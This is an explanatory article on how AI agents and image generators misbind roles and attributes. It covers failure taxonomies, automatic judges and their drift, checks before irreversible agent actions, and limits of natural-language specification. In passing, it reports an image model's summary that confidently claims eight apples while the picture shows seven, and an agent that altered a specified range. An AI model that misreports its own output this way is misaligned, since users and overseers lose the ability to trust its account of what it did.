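| FaithQA: model judges a summary instead of an answer | Goal substitution | No |
| AirPods connected without the audio changes | Underspecification | No |
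| User's AirPods connected instead of the colleague's (hypothetical) | Possessive error | Yes |

### How much agent failure is misbinding

*AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) looks more broadly at why agents fail. Annotators examined 170 failed runs from online retail, cloud maintenance, web browsing, software development and other tasks. For each run, they identified the first error from which the agent did not recover and assigned it one of nine causes. The counts in the table are approximate because they are calculated from the published percentages, and they add up to 169.

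| Cause of the decisive error | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreted a tool's output | 52 | 31% |
| Departed from the instructions or plan | 41 | 24% |
| Lacked information from the user | 21 | 12% |
| Invented, altered or omitted information | 17 | 10% |
| Misread the user's goal or constraints | 13 | 8% |
| Ran into a safety or access restriction | 10 | 6% |
| Lost its connection to a tool | 8 | 5% |
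| Had no tool for the request | 6 | 4% |
| Made an invalid tool call | 1 | 1% |

The closest category to misbinding is misreading the user's goal or constraints, which caused about 8% of the failures. Probably only some of these were binding errors, since an agent can misread a request in other ways. In the retail runs, GPT-4o failed 39 of 115 tasks, and about six of those failures, or 5% of all attempts, came from a misread goal.

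However, the 8% is not an upper limit. An agent that plans correctly but sends a file to the wrong person might count as departing from the plan. An agent that reads two customers' orders and attributes the first order's status to the second has misinterpreted a tool's output. That is also a binding error, but it concerns the data rather than the user's instruction.

Invalid tool calls provide little information about swapped arguments. A tool can reject a call with a missing recipient or a badly formed address. But if an agent swaps Ana and Ben, both names are valid, so the tool accepts the call.

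Researchers have not measured what share of agent failures are misbindings in the strict sense. Missing information, departures from the plan and misread tool outputs are much more prominent than reversed roles or exchanged owners in the failures whose causes they have described. To measure the share, annotators would have to compare each argument of a tool call with the phrase in the request that determined it, and record exchanged arguments separately from missing or invented ones.

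## Detecting a misreading that the system does not report

Suppose a user asks an agent to send Ana's report to Ben, and the agent sends Ben's report to Ana. The agent will normally say it has finished. This is a *silent misinterpretation*, in which the system acts on a wrong reading of an instruction and gives the user no sign that the reading is in doubt.

Misbinding is especially likely to go unnoticed because every element the user asked for is present. A misbound message still has a recipient and an attachment, and the user mentioned both names. A picture with two colours swapped still contains both colours. Reversing roles can even make a picture look more normal than the correct one, as when the user asks for a mouse chasing a cat and gets a cat chasing a mouse.

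The size of a misunderstanding is a poor guide to how easily people notice it, as Abbaschian (2026) argues in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, a synthesis of work from nine fields. If M is the meaning the speaker intended and M̂ is the meaning the listener reconstructed, a misunderstanding occurs when

d(M, M̂) ≥ τ,

where d measures the difference between the two meanings and τ is the point at which the difference would change what the listener does, commits to or concludes. *Recoverability*, or how readily the participants can notice and correct the error, is a separate quantity. A large error may be easy to recover from because it produces obvious inconsistencies, while a small but consequential one can leave everything looking ordinary. Two exchanged names are an error of the second kind.

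Of the taxonomy's eleven mechanisms, eight create misunderstandings, two mainly make existing ones worse, and one, "repair failure", determines whether anyone notices and corrects them. None of the eight covers failing to parse an unambiguous sentence. "Encoding ambiguity" requires wording with more than one plausible reading, and in "referential misalignment" the two parties connect the same expression to different things. This omission is understandable because the taxonomy draws mostly on research about people, who seldom misread "a red cube and a blue sphere".

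Repair failure is more relevant to misbinding. Abbaschian cites a survey of twelve languages in which people interrupted a conversation to fix a problem about once every 1.4 minutes. In another study he cites, people did this less often when they knew that an artificial agent had produced the words they were hearing. The taxonomy includes no estimate of the number of undetected misunderstandings, which are by nature hard to count.

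### What the system and the viewer notice

A system's own account of its work does not reliably reveal a misreading. In *Banana100*, Tang, Arunshankar and colleagues (2026) had Nano Banana Pro edit 13 starting images repeatedly, 100 steps at a time, and collected 28,000 results. The model returns each image with a summary of its reasoning, which ends with an evaluation of the image. Occasionally the evaluation identified a mismatch and the model tried again. More often it indicated full confidence, even when the image completely failed to follow the prompt.

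In one series, the prompt asked for one more apple on a table at each step. For three consecutive steps, the summary correctly stated that there were seven apples and gave the new total as eight, but the picture still had seven. At the next step, the model added a whole row of apples. Visual noise was obvious to a viewer after about 5 to 10 steps, but the summaries first mentioned it, on average, between steps 20 and 37, depending on the image.

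Tang and colleagues describe the misplaced confidence but don't say how often it occurs. Repeated editing is also harder than drawing a single picture, and the failures they describe are mainly wrong counts, replaced objects and failed rotations, not misbindings. But the apple example shows that a system can state the task correctly and still produce the wrong result.

Image quality scores can't show that a system misread the prompt, because they are usually calculated without it. They may not measure quality well either, since none of 21 common measures consistently gave degraded pictures worse scores than clean ones.

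Close inspection of a picture can reveal many faults, but a misbinding need not look like one. In *When Composition Doesn't Add Up* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 29 participants spent about ten hours each examining 600 pictures by Midjourney, Imagen and FLUX. The prompts described several things with various attributes and relations. After the researchers excluded six unreliable participants, most of the remaining 23 saw no defect in 154 of the pictures. Only 18 of those 154 pictures came from the categories for people and hands.

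Participants had to mark visible defects, such as malformed hands or illogical perspective, and the published procedure does not include comparing a picture with its prompt. If the prompt asked for a red cube and a blue sphere, a well-drawn blue cube beside a well-drawn red sphere would pass this inspection. A viewer can catch the swap only by checking the color of each object against the prompt.

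### Checking a picture against the prompt

Most current automatic checks use a vision-language model as the judge. VQAScore, the scorer in the study of role bias, uses the model's probability of answering "yes" to one question about the whole prompt. TIFA uses a language model to split the prompt into several questions and counts the correct answers. Davidsonian Scene Graph also uses several questions but derives them from a graph of the prompt.

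Kamath and colleagues designed Soft-TIFA for GenEval 2. It uses one question per atom and scores with the judge's probabilities instead of its final answers. In the table, N is the number of questions, aᵢ is the right answer to question i, and âᵢ is the judge's answer. The expression [âᵢ = aᵢ] is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't.

| Method | Score for a picture | AUROC on GenEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
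| TIFA | (1/N) Σ [âᵢ = aᵢ] | 91.6 |
| VQAScore | P("yes") for the whole prompt | 92.4 |
| Soft-TIFA, arithmetic mean | (1/N) Σ P(aᵢ) | 93.0 |
| Soft-TIFA, geometric mean | (Π P(aᵢ))^(1/N) | 94.5 |

AUROC is the chance, here as a percentage, that a randomly picked correct picture scores higher than a randomly picked wrong one. Guessing would give 50. All four methods used the same judge, Qwen3-VL-8B. Switching from VQAScore to the geometric version of Soft-TIFA cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 7.6% to 5.5%. With GPT-4o as the judge instead, VQAScore did slightly worse, at 91.2. These figures cover all kinds of error in the benchmark, not just misbinding.

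The two means treat a swap quite differently. Suppose the picture shows a blue cube and a red sphere, and the judge is 99% sure that each shape is present but gives only a 5% probability to each requested colour. Then

arithmetic mean = (0.99 + 0.99 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 4 = 0.52
geometric mean = (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.05 × 0.05)^(1/4) ≈ 0.22.

The arithmetic mean credits the picture for the half that is right, while the geometric mean penalises it for failing as a whole.

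Both depend on questions that preserve the binding, such as "Is the cube red?" If the questions asked about shapes and colours separately, the picture would pass even with the colours on the wrong shapes.

GenEval 2 can generate its questions from the same templates as its prompts, so they cover every atom. With ordinary prompts, a language model has to extract the requirements, and it can misread the prompt. Mun, Cho and Ok (2026), in *EPIC*, measured how often this happens by having another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compare each prompt with the list of requirements their system extracted from it. The list was complete for 781 of 800 GenEval 2 prompts but for only 147 of 200 prompts from DrawBench, a more varied benchmark. Of the 19 faulty lists for GenEval 2, 15 left out an action and four linked a relation to the wrong things. A checker that works from such a list could approve a misbound picture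 or reject a correct one.

### Judges that fall behind

A judge that works well when a benchmark comes out can become unreliable as generators change. Kamath and colleagues call this *benchmark drift*. They collected more than 23,000 human judgements of pictures made for the original GenEval and compared them with the scores from its automatic judge. The table gives the percentage of pictures that the human raters and the automatic judge each accepted, for prompts that had not been rewritten.

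| Generator | GenEval's judge | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Nano Banana) | 75.4 | 93.1 |

The judge's scores were within about three points of the human raters' scores for the two oldest generators, but 17.7 points too low for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. This drift also changed the ranking, since the judge scored Gemini 2.5 Flash Image six points below Qwen-Image, while people rated it slightly higher.

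Newer judges can drift too. Kamath and colleagues tested VQAScore with three Qwen models released between August 2024 and September 2025. Each was most accurate on pictures from generators older than itself. Soft-TIFA's accuracy declined less, possibly because simple questions are easier to answer about an unfamiliar kind of picture.

An audit in *EPIC* also suggests that GenEval's judge now rejects many good pictures. GPT-5.5 examined 227 pictures that the judge had rejected and accepted 190 of them (84%), including 75 of the 90 that tested colours on two objects. The judge had classified a red apple as pink in one picture and missed a stop sign in another. The audit left out pictures that the judge had accepted, so it does not measure the judge's overall error rate. GPT-5.5 can also make mistakes, and people did not check its verdicts.

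*EPIC* is designed mainly to correct pictures automatically. It derives a list of requirements once from the user's original prompt and checks every attempt against that list, so an error in judging one picture can't alter the standard for the next. The system marks each requirement as satisfied, uncertain or violated. It then edits the picture if the fault is local, such as a wrong colour, and usually starts again if the layout is wrong.

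With FLUX.2-Klein-9B as the generator, this correction process raised the geometric Soft-TIFA score on GenEval 2 from 34.2 to 71.5. It took an average of 13.6 generations or edits per prompt, and 176 seconds instead of about four. The score for verbs rose only from 37.6 to 41.6. On DrawBench, people who compared the corrected pictures with single attempts did not significantly prefer either for matching the prompt.

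*EPIC*'s own checker was also weakest on roles. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed 1,000 of the checker's decisions without seeing its verdicts. When the checker had marked a requirement as satisfied, the reviewer agreed 98.5% of the time for attributes but 80.9% for actions and roles. The checker also recognised only 36.7% of the action and role requirements that the reviewer considered satisfied, so it would often have discarded a good picture. The estimates for actions and roles rest on 60 decisions, and the reference answers came from another model.

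### When the checker makes the same mistake

A checker reduces errors only if it catches mistakes that the generator makes. Let e be the share of outputs that are misbound, c the share of those that the checker catches, and r the share of correct outputs that it wrongly rejects. The share of accepted outputs that are still wrong is

e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − r)].

Suppose 10% of outputs are misbound, and the checker catches 90% of them and wrongly rejects 5% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, it accepts 10 that are wrong and 855 that are right, so about 1.2% of accepted outputs are wrong. If the checker tends to misread the same sentences as the generator and catches only half of the errors, it accepts 50 wrong outputs and the share rises to 5.5%. The acceptance rates in the two cases are close, 86.5% and 90.5%, so the user can't tell from them which checker is in use.

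These rates are invented, but *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) provides measured ones. The study compared two ways of getting better pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. In the first, the generator drew 16 pictures and a vision-language model picked one. In the second, a further-trained version of the generator drew a single picture. People and a second vision-language model both judged the results for 398 prompts.

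This second model accepted 95% of the correct pictures from each method. But it also accepted 34.7% of the wrong pictures that the first model had picked, compared with 18.8% of the wrong pictures from the specially trained generator. It therefore rated the two methods equally, while people found the trained generator correct about five percentage points more often. Bhatnagar explains that the first model had chosen each of its picks over 15 others, so the remaining mistakes were of a kind that such models tend to miss. The wrong pictures also came from different versions of the generator, which may explain part of the gap.

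The next table applies the formula to these measurements, again assuming that 10% of outputs are wrong. In the last row, a picture has to pass both the vision-language model and a judge that uses an object detector.

| Checker | Wrong outputs caught | Correct outputs rejected | Wrong share of accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, mostly different errors | 90% | 5% | 1.2% |
| Invented, shares the misreading | 50% | 5% | 5.5% |
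| Vision-language model, after a similar model picked | 65.3% | 5% | 3.9% |
| The same model plus a detector | 89.0% | 22.1% | 1.5% |

Combining two different kinds of judge removed most of the remaining errors but also discarded more than a fifth of the correct pictures. The detector was biased towards pictures from the specially trained generator, which had learned from a similar detector. It recognised 89.7% of that generator's correct pictures but only 78.9% of the correct picks. Bhatnagar's error rates include wrong counts and positions as well as misbindings, so the rates for misbinding alone could differ.

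Vision-language models also misbind when they interpret images. *InstaBind-Lite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on photographs with three to six objects of the same kind, such as a row of cars, using questions such as "What color is the leftmost car?" Between 5.8% and 34.0% of all answers gave the colour or position of another of these objects. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the lowest rate and LLaVA 1.5, a much older model, the highest. For every model, more than three-quarters of these errors involved a neighbouring object.

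A test that checks only whether the answer matches something in the picture would miss these errors, because the colour does appear there. The results cover colours in photographs, so they may not apply to actions or to generated images. *VLTest* (2026), which searches for failures caused by the combination of a picture and a text, also found that more than half of the failures it sampled and attributed involved attribute binding or spatial composition. Judges therefore probably share some weaknesses with the generators they check.

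### Checking the reading before acting

An agent that sends files or moves money may produce nothing to inspect until it has acted. It can turn a request into a plan, such as a list of tool calls with their arguments, and check the plan before acting. The table shows four ways to do this for "send Ana's report to Ben".

| Check | What happens before anything is sent |
|---|---|
| Reversed sentence | The agent also plans "send Ben's report to Ana", and software compares the two plans |
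| Paraphrases | The agent also plans "Ben should receive the report that belongs to Ana", and software checks that the plans match |
| Read-back | The user sees the recipient and the file and confirms them |
| Question | The agent asks which report to send if Ana has two |

The reversed sentence tests whether the grammar affects the plan. If both versions lead to the same plan, at least one plan must be wrong. The check requires only one extra plan, but the evidence for it is indirect. DALL-E 3 and four other generators tended to produce the common scene whichever animal the prompt named as the chaser, and comparing the two results would have exposed this. A system that always reverses the roles will still pass, because it will produce two different plans, both wrong. MiniCPM-V-4.5 had a consistent fault of this kind when it matched German sentences to pictures. The check is also useless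 for a symmetrical relation such as "next to", where both versions should give the same result.

Comparing a model's results for paraphrases of an instruction can reveal a misreading when the error depends on the wording. GPT-Image, for example, was less accurate on edits with two subjects when the instruction named them from right to left, so reversing the order would sometimes have changed the result. If the results disagree, at least one reading is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which, and the readings can both be wrong even when the results agree.

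Suppose each of two readings of a request is wrong 10% of the time and only one wrong reading is possible. If the errors are independent, both readings are right in 81% of cases and both are wrong in 1%, so about 1.2% of the matching pairs are wrong. The readings disagree on the other 18% of requests, which need further checking. If the second reading repeats the first one's error half the time, 5.6% of the matching pairs are wrong. Each paraphrase requires another plan, and the model that writes the paraphrase may change the binding by mistake.

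Read-back lets the user, the one person who knows what the request meant, check how the system understood it. It works only if the user sees what the system will actually do. An agent can repeat "I'll send Ana's report to Ben" while its tool call has the names in the wrong places, just as Nano Banana Pro's summary listed eight apples beside a picture of seven. The confirmation message should therefore be generated directly from the tool call and show the address and the file name. A preview of the attachment would also help the user catch a file with a misleading name.

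Read-back requires the user's attention, and people may approve a routine message without reading it. Research on conversation that Abbaschian reviews has found that apparent acceptance can hide a misunderstanding and that people readily take silence for agreement. An agent that proceeds unless the user objects also treats silence as agreement.

A clarifying question helps most when the request leaves something out. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of a banking chatbot asked to pay the rent. The user expects a credit card payment at the end of the month, but the chatbot pays at once from the current account and causes an overdraft.

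Sikes and Sreedharan tested language models on 500 planning problems from five domains, such as stacking blocks and delivering goods. Each problem hid one to five of the user's goals, and the model had to work out the full set from the user's plan and other information. None of the models asked a question unprompted, but they had been instructed to answer immediately. Without questions and with the better of two prompts, Qwen3.5-27B found every hidden goal in 15–56% of the problems, depending on the domain. Telling models to ask questions first improved performance greatly in some domains but not all. Another language model that knew the goals played the user, so the study doesn't show how well real people would answer or how many questions they would tolerate.

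None of these problems involved misbinding, and questions are a weaker defence against it. The instruction "send Ana's report to Ben" leaves nothing out, so to catch a misreading, an agent would have to ask about the binding itself ("Should Ben receive Ana's report?"), which amounts to a read-back.

The timing of a check matters most when an action can't be undone. Judging the result works for pictures because a bad one can be discarded, and *EPIC* depends on discarding many attempts. Once an agent has sent a payment or a private message, the same check can only reveal the damage. Testing with the reversed sentence or paraphrases is safe only if the agent can plan without executing anything. Even then, a consistent misreading can pass both tests, so neither is enough on its own for an irreversible step. The user can still catch such an error if the agent reads back the actual arguments and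 waits for an explicit answer. In a long task, where later arguments depend on earlier results, one approval at the start is too early, so the agent has to ask again just before each irreversible step.

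## Whether natural language itself is the limit

People make two separate complaints about prompting. One is that current models misread clear sentences, as when a generator given "a red cube and a blue sphere" draws a blue cube. The other is that ordinary language is poorly suited to specifying exact goals, however well the reader understands it. A better model would fix the misreading, but it wouldn't shorten the description a user has to write to get one particular picture.

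### Architecture or scale

Marcus and some other researchers attribute misreading to the basic design of the models. Vatsa, Bharati and Singh make this case in *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a survey of negation, counting and spatial relations. Attention works with continuous weights, so an image network has no explicit step that counts objects or checks whether a condition holds. When a request conflicts with what pictures usually show, the model can produce the usual picture instead. Training data does little to correct this, because explicit negation appears in only about 0.4% of the captions in MS COCO, a standard collection, and fewer than 2% of training samples show more than five of something.

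Vatsa and colleagues also define a measure of how much requirements interfere with one another:

ρ = F / (F_count × F_spatial × F_negation),

where F is the chance that a picture meets every requirement and the other terms are the chances of meeting each kind alone. If the requirements don't interfere, ρ is 1. In their illustration, a model succeeds 70% of the time on each kind, which should give 34% on all three together, but interference (ρ ≈ 0.58) reduces this to about 20%. These figures are an example, not a measurement. Results on the longest GenEval 2 prompts do show a similar shortfall.

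The shortfall is better established than its cause. Vatsa and colleagues claim that larger models don't help, but the only evidence they cite is the reports on DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 3, from 2023 and 2024. They also point out that satisfying many spatial constraints at once is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. But this is equally true for a human artist or a logic program, and it has little bearing on a request for a cup on a table. Wang, Fan and Pan trained small networks with ordinary attention from scratch, and the networks learned both to bind colours to shapes and to put the shapes in the right places. Attention can therefore support binding, at least in simple scenes.

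Gwern had made the opposite diagnosis in 2022, in a reply to Swimmer963 titled *Scaling Image Generation Will Work*. DALL-E 2 condensed each prompt into a single CLIP vector, and a network based on GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI generator, produced the image from it. OpenAI's comparison suggested this design was worse than GLIDE at giving two cubes different colours. CLIP's text encoder was also very small, with about 60 million parameters, and had learned only from short captions. Gwern predicted that existing language models would do much better in its place, with "no need for hypothetical new architectures".

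A recent experiment supports part of this view. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation*, kept the image network fixed and changed only the language model that expands the user's request into a detailed description. None of the language models had special training for the task. Accuracy on GenEval++, a test of how well pictures match their prompts, rose from 46.4% with a model of 0.8 billion parameters to 86.8% with one of 397 billion. The smallest model often got stuck in a loop before producing a valid description, so the increase overstates the benefit of size.

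In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied the amount and variety of training data separately. They found that variety, rather than amount, determined how well vision models handled new combinations. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* found that larger text encoders improved performance overall but barely helped with some compositional skills.

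### A bet on five pictures

In June 2022, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that image generators would soon handle such scenes. Vitor considered the problem "AI-complete", or about as hard as general intelligence. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) gives the terms. A generator would draw ten pictures for each of five prompts, which included a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail and an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. Alexander would win if, by 1 June 2025, at least one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail for three of the five prompts.

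| Pictures from | Generator | Prompts passed | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 of 5 | Evaluators at Surge, a data-labelling company |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Edwin Chen of Surge |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander |

Alexander claimed victory in September 2022 but withdrew the claim after Surge's evaluators disagreed. Gwern, the agreed referee, ruled in 2025 that Alexander had won.

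The terms were lenient, since a model with only a 7% chance of getting each picture right has about a 52% chance (1 − 0.93¹⁰) of getting at least one of ten right. Alexander reports that GPT-4o did better than the terms required, succeeding on the first try.

Two of the prompts were also poor tests because they were ambiguous. Readers of Astral Codex Ten pointed out in 2022 that the astronaut could be wearing the lipstick, and that in "a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat", the man could be wearing the hat. A picture with the lipstick on the astronaut might therefore show a correct reading that Alexander had not intended. The llama's bell was a better test, and DALL-E 3 still failed it in 2024.

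In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded the bet but denied that it showed general mastery, partly because developers could have trained their models on the prompts, which had been public for three years. He quickly found new failures. GPT-4o failed four times to draw a row of five characters that included a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. In one attempt, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel. These errors were in the number of parts, not in which character had them. Alexander had also published a failure on a longer prompt about a fox with a newspaper, a basketball and a raven.

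Ernest Davis, who has examined such failures with Marcus, found rapid progress on similar prompts. In *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025), he gave ChatGPT up to three attempts at each of 17 pictures and described any error after each attempt. ChatGPT failed on 11 of them in November 2024 but on only four in July 2025. It correctly drew a white bicycle with green wheels, which it had previously gotten wrong three times, but its airplane with eagle's wings still had ordinary wings as well. Most of these prompts dated from 2022, so Marcus's concern about published prompts applies here too.

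| Prediction | Made | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander: a few months of research would remove such errors | 2022 | Too optimistic, since the bet took about three years |
| Alexander: a generator would pass three of the five prompts by June 2025 | 2022 | Correct |
| Vitor: a true solution is "AI-complete" | 2022 | Wrong for these five prompts |
| Gwern: existing kinds of language model would fix complex scenes | 2022 | Largely correct for short prompts, though other parts of the systems changed too |
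| Marcus: clear failures will still be easy to find at the end of 2027 | 2025 | Open |

Overall, people who expected existing methods to achieve a lot have been more accurate than those who expected a barrier. Marcus's prediction may still come true, because researchers who look for difficult prompts continue to find them, as GenOlympiad showed in October 2026. Alexander suggested that longer prompts would require a system to draw part of a picture, check it against the prompt and continue. Consistent with this, agents that check and edit their pictures have since raised GenEval 2 scores substantially.

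### The length of an exact description

Some people in the technology industry expect ordinary language to replace programming languages. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said in June 2025 that the new programming language is called "human". In *Position*, Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026) argue that ordinary language can't completely replace programming languages, even with a perfect model, because exact descriptions in words become too long. They begin with a "ladder of specification", which orders descriptions by how much they leave open.

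| Level | Example | What the speaker leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Overspecification | "a cat, not a dog" | Nothing, and part of the description is redundant |
| Full specification | Code or exact colour values | Nothing relevant |
| Pragmatic underspecification | "professional styling" | Details that the listener should infer |
| Indifferent underspecification | "any reasonable color scheme" | Details that the speaker doesn't care about |

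Ordinary language is efficient because speakers can leave out what listeners can infer and what doesn't matter. For example, a speaker may accept any reasonable colour scheme but expect the listener to infer what professional styling looks like, so a wrong guess about the styling is a failure of communication. Leaving things out saves less effort as speakers become more particular about what they want.

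To make this precise, let Y be the output the user has in mind. The *task specificity* σ is the least information about Y, in bits, that the result must contain to be acceptable almost every time. If all outputs are equally likely,

σ = log₂(number of possible outputs / number of acceptable outputs).

It is low when the user would accept any poem. It reaches its maximum, the entropy H(Y), when the user would accept only the exact output they have in mind.

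The *translation gap* Δ is the extra length that results from describing a specialised subject in a general-purpose language. An efficient code gives its shortest expressions to the most common things. Most bananas in pictures are yellow, but people seldom write "yellow banana", so a code based on ordinary English would use too many bits for the usual case. Formally,

Δ = Σ p_M(y) log₂[p_M(y) / p_NL(y)],

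where p_M(y) is the probability that a user wants output y, and p_NL(y) is the probability that ordinary language assigns to it. The gap is zero only if the two distributions match, and one language can't match every subject.

The main result follows in three steps:

1. The system learns about Y only from the description, so the description must carry at least σ bits about Y. Putting them into words adds the gap, so the length in words is at least σ + Δ.
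2. A formal description, such as a program or an image file, specifies the whole output regardless of what the task needs. Its average length is H(Y) + R, where R is the redundancy of the formal language.
3. The formal description is therefore at least as short whenever σ + Δ ≥ H(Y) + R, or σ ≥ H(Y) + R − Δ.

The right-hand side of the last inequality is the crossover point. Since σ can't exceed H(Y), the crossover comes before the task is fully specific only if Δ is greater than R, which means ordinary language must waste more on the subject than the formal language does.

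Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely designs for an icon, so H(Y) = 10 bits. Let R be 1 bit and Δ be 3 bits. A formal description always takes 11 bits, and the crossover is at 10 + 1 − 3 = 8 bits.

| Acceptable designs | σ | Minimum length in words | Formal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2 bits | 5 bits | 11 bits |
| 16 | 6 bits | 9 bits | 11 bits |
| 4 | 8 bits | 11 bits | 11 bits |
| 1 | 10 bits | 13 bits | 11 bits |

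A description in words can be much shorter than a formal one if the user would accept any of 256 designs, but the formal one is shorter if only one design will do. If R were 4 bits instead of 1, the crossover would be at 11 bits, which no task could reach.

The proof adds the whole translation gap to every description, however little the description has to convey, which is questionable. If every design were acceptable, the user wouldn't need to write anything, yet the minimum would still be 3 bits. A partial description should presumably add only part of the gap. If the gap grew in proportion to σ, the crossover in the example would move from 8 bits to about 8.5, so the conclusion would still hold.

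Wagner and colleagues also calculate that picking out one image of 250 by 250 pixels from all possible ones would take at least 300,000 characters, about the length of a novel. This length reflects the demand for complete precision more than a weakness of words, since an uncompressed image file holds the same amount of information, 1.5 million bits. But a person can produce the file with a camera or a drawing program without specifying each bit. Apart from length, people have to learn a formal language before they can use it, which Wagner and colleagues acknowledge favours natural language.

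### What a misreading adds

The bound concerns length, so it would hold even if the reader never made a mistake. It also gives no special reason to avoid words when stating bindings. "A dog chases a cat" and "a cat chases a dog" are equally long and differ only in word order. Describing the exact shade of every pixel in ordinary language would take a great many words, but a short sentence is enough to say who is chasing whom.

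When a reader misbinds a description, the user has to try again. Wagner and colleagues recognise that trial and error increases the total length of the description in words and lowers the crossover point. In the icon example with 16 acceptable designs, words take at least 9 bits and the formal description takes 11. If each attempt has an independent probability q of being right, and the user repeats the whole description until it works, the expected total for words is at least 9/q bits. Words then lose their advantage if q is below 9/11, or about 82%.

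This calculation assumes that the user catches every error. If the user misses one, the short description seems to have worked, but the result is wrong. Repeating the sentence is also useless if the model always misreads it in the same way.

### Structured prompts between two models

Chen and colleagues tested an alternative to prose inside an image generator. Their system converts the user's request into JSON, a text format with named fields. Each object has its own entry with a short description, the corners of a box marking its position, and fields for properties such as colour, material and pose. A separate list describes relations between objects. The image network is trained to generate images from these entries.

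The comparison version, called "matched natural language", used ordinary prose in place of JSON. Both versions started from the same image network and language model and were trained on the same pictures for the same number of steps. The first three rows of the table show the share of pictures that were correct. The last row shows the geometric-mean score on GenEval 2, which is not a percentage of fully correct pictures.

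| Test | Matched natural language | Structured prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval, overall | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| GenEval, colours on two objects | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| GenEval, position | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| GenEval 2 | 56.2 | 72.5 |

The structured version did slightly better on GenEval and much better on the longer prompts of GenEval 2. The difference in colour binding is about 16 of GenEval's usual 400 pictures, which could be chance. Chen and colleagues note that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the JSON format, because the structured prompts contain more detailed information, such as exact coordinates.

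Users wrote their requests in ordinary English in both versions. The experiment therefore shows that prose is a worse way for a language model to pass instructions to an image network, but not that English is a bad way for a person to instruct the language model. If anything, it suggests the opposite, since the same English requests led to better pictures once the system handled them differently.

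A complete format also requires decisions that the user never made. To train the language model, Chen and colleagues generated 172,208 explanations of how to get from a short caption to a full JSON description. A judge model accepted only 34.2% of them. Of the rejected explanations, 71.9% included imagined details without enough justification. The model that wrote the explanations had access to the original picture, which probably made this fault more common. But any system that must give every object a box and a colour has to choose whatever the request left open.

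### Other ways to state a goal

Users can also give some of this information directly, without relying on a model to extract it from a sentence.

| Form | What it can settle | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Layout of labelled boxes | Where each object goes | Who is chasing whom |
| Scene graph | Attributes, roles and owners | Exact position and appearance |
| Reference image | An appearance that is hard to describe | What to copy from it, and onto what |
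| Code | The steps a computer should follow | Whether those steps achieve the goal |
| Tests | The results in the cases they cover | Everything they don't cover |
| Formal specification | Conditions that every result must meet | Conditions that the writer forgot or misstated |

Layouts and scene graphs make bindings explicit, but someone has to produce them, and the image network still has to follow them. Vatsa and colleagues report that these representations improve accuracy but require costly annotations, and that layouts may be impractical for complex scenes.

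Reference images save the user from describing a particular face or jacket. Taylor-Watt reports in *When AI image generators can research, reason and render text* that Nano Banana Pro accepts up to 14 at once. But the user still has to say how to use them. "Put the hat from the first picture on the girl in the second" requires the same kind of binding as an ordinary prompt, and a model can misread it in the same way.

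Code can also contain swaps. The result of send("Ana", "Ben") depends on which argument the function expects first. Naming the arguments, as in send(report_of="Ana", to="Ben"), shows whose report it is and who receives it. Tests are useful because they check the outcome without repeating the instruction. A test that requires the recipient to be Ben and the report to be Ana's would catch a swap if it ran before the agent sent anything. A test that the signal range ran from 7 to 50 would have exposed Claude Code's change to 8–48 in the gravitational-wave study. But a model that writes both the code and the test may misread the instruction the same way in both.

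These forms can supplement words. Wagner and colleagues recommend, for example, describing the general idea in words and sketching the layout. Chen and colleagues' JSON already mixes the two, since many of its fields contain short English phrases. A user can edit one field, such as an object's material or position, and redraw the picture while keeping much of the rest.

### Formal specifications can also be wrong

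In Wagner and colleagues' model, the formal route leads directly from the output the user has in mind to the result, without errors. In practice, a person has to write the formal description and may not write what they mean. Take the request that every cube should have a sphere behind it. A natural translation into logic is

∀x [Cube(x) → ∃y (Sphere(y) ∧ Behind(y, x))].

An empty scene satisfies the rule that every cube must have a sphere behind it, because the scene contains no cubes. Software could prove that the scene meets the specification, and the user would still have a blank picture. The writer should have added ∃x Cube(x), which requires at least one cube. People seldom state this condition in conversation because listeners assume it.

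Formal languages also can't express preferences that users haven't yet discovered. The ladder of specification includes such preferences under pragmatic underspecification, but programmers have the same problem when they learn only from the first version that the text is too small. Exact notation can also make binding errors harder for people to spot. Most readers of English would notice "the cat chases the dog" in place of "the dog chases the cat", but chases(y, x) is easy to mistake for chases(x, y).

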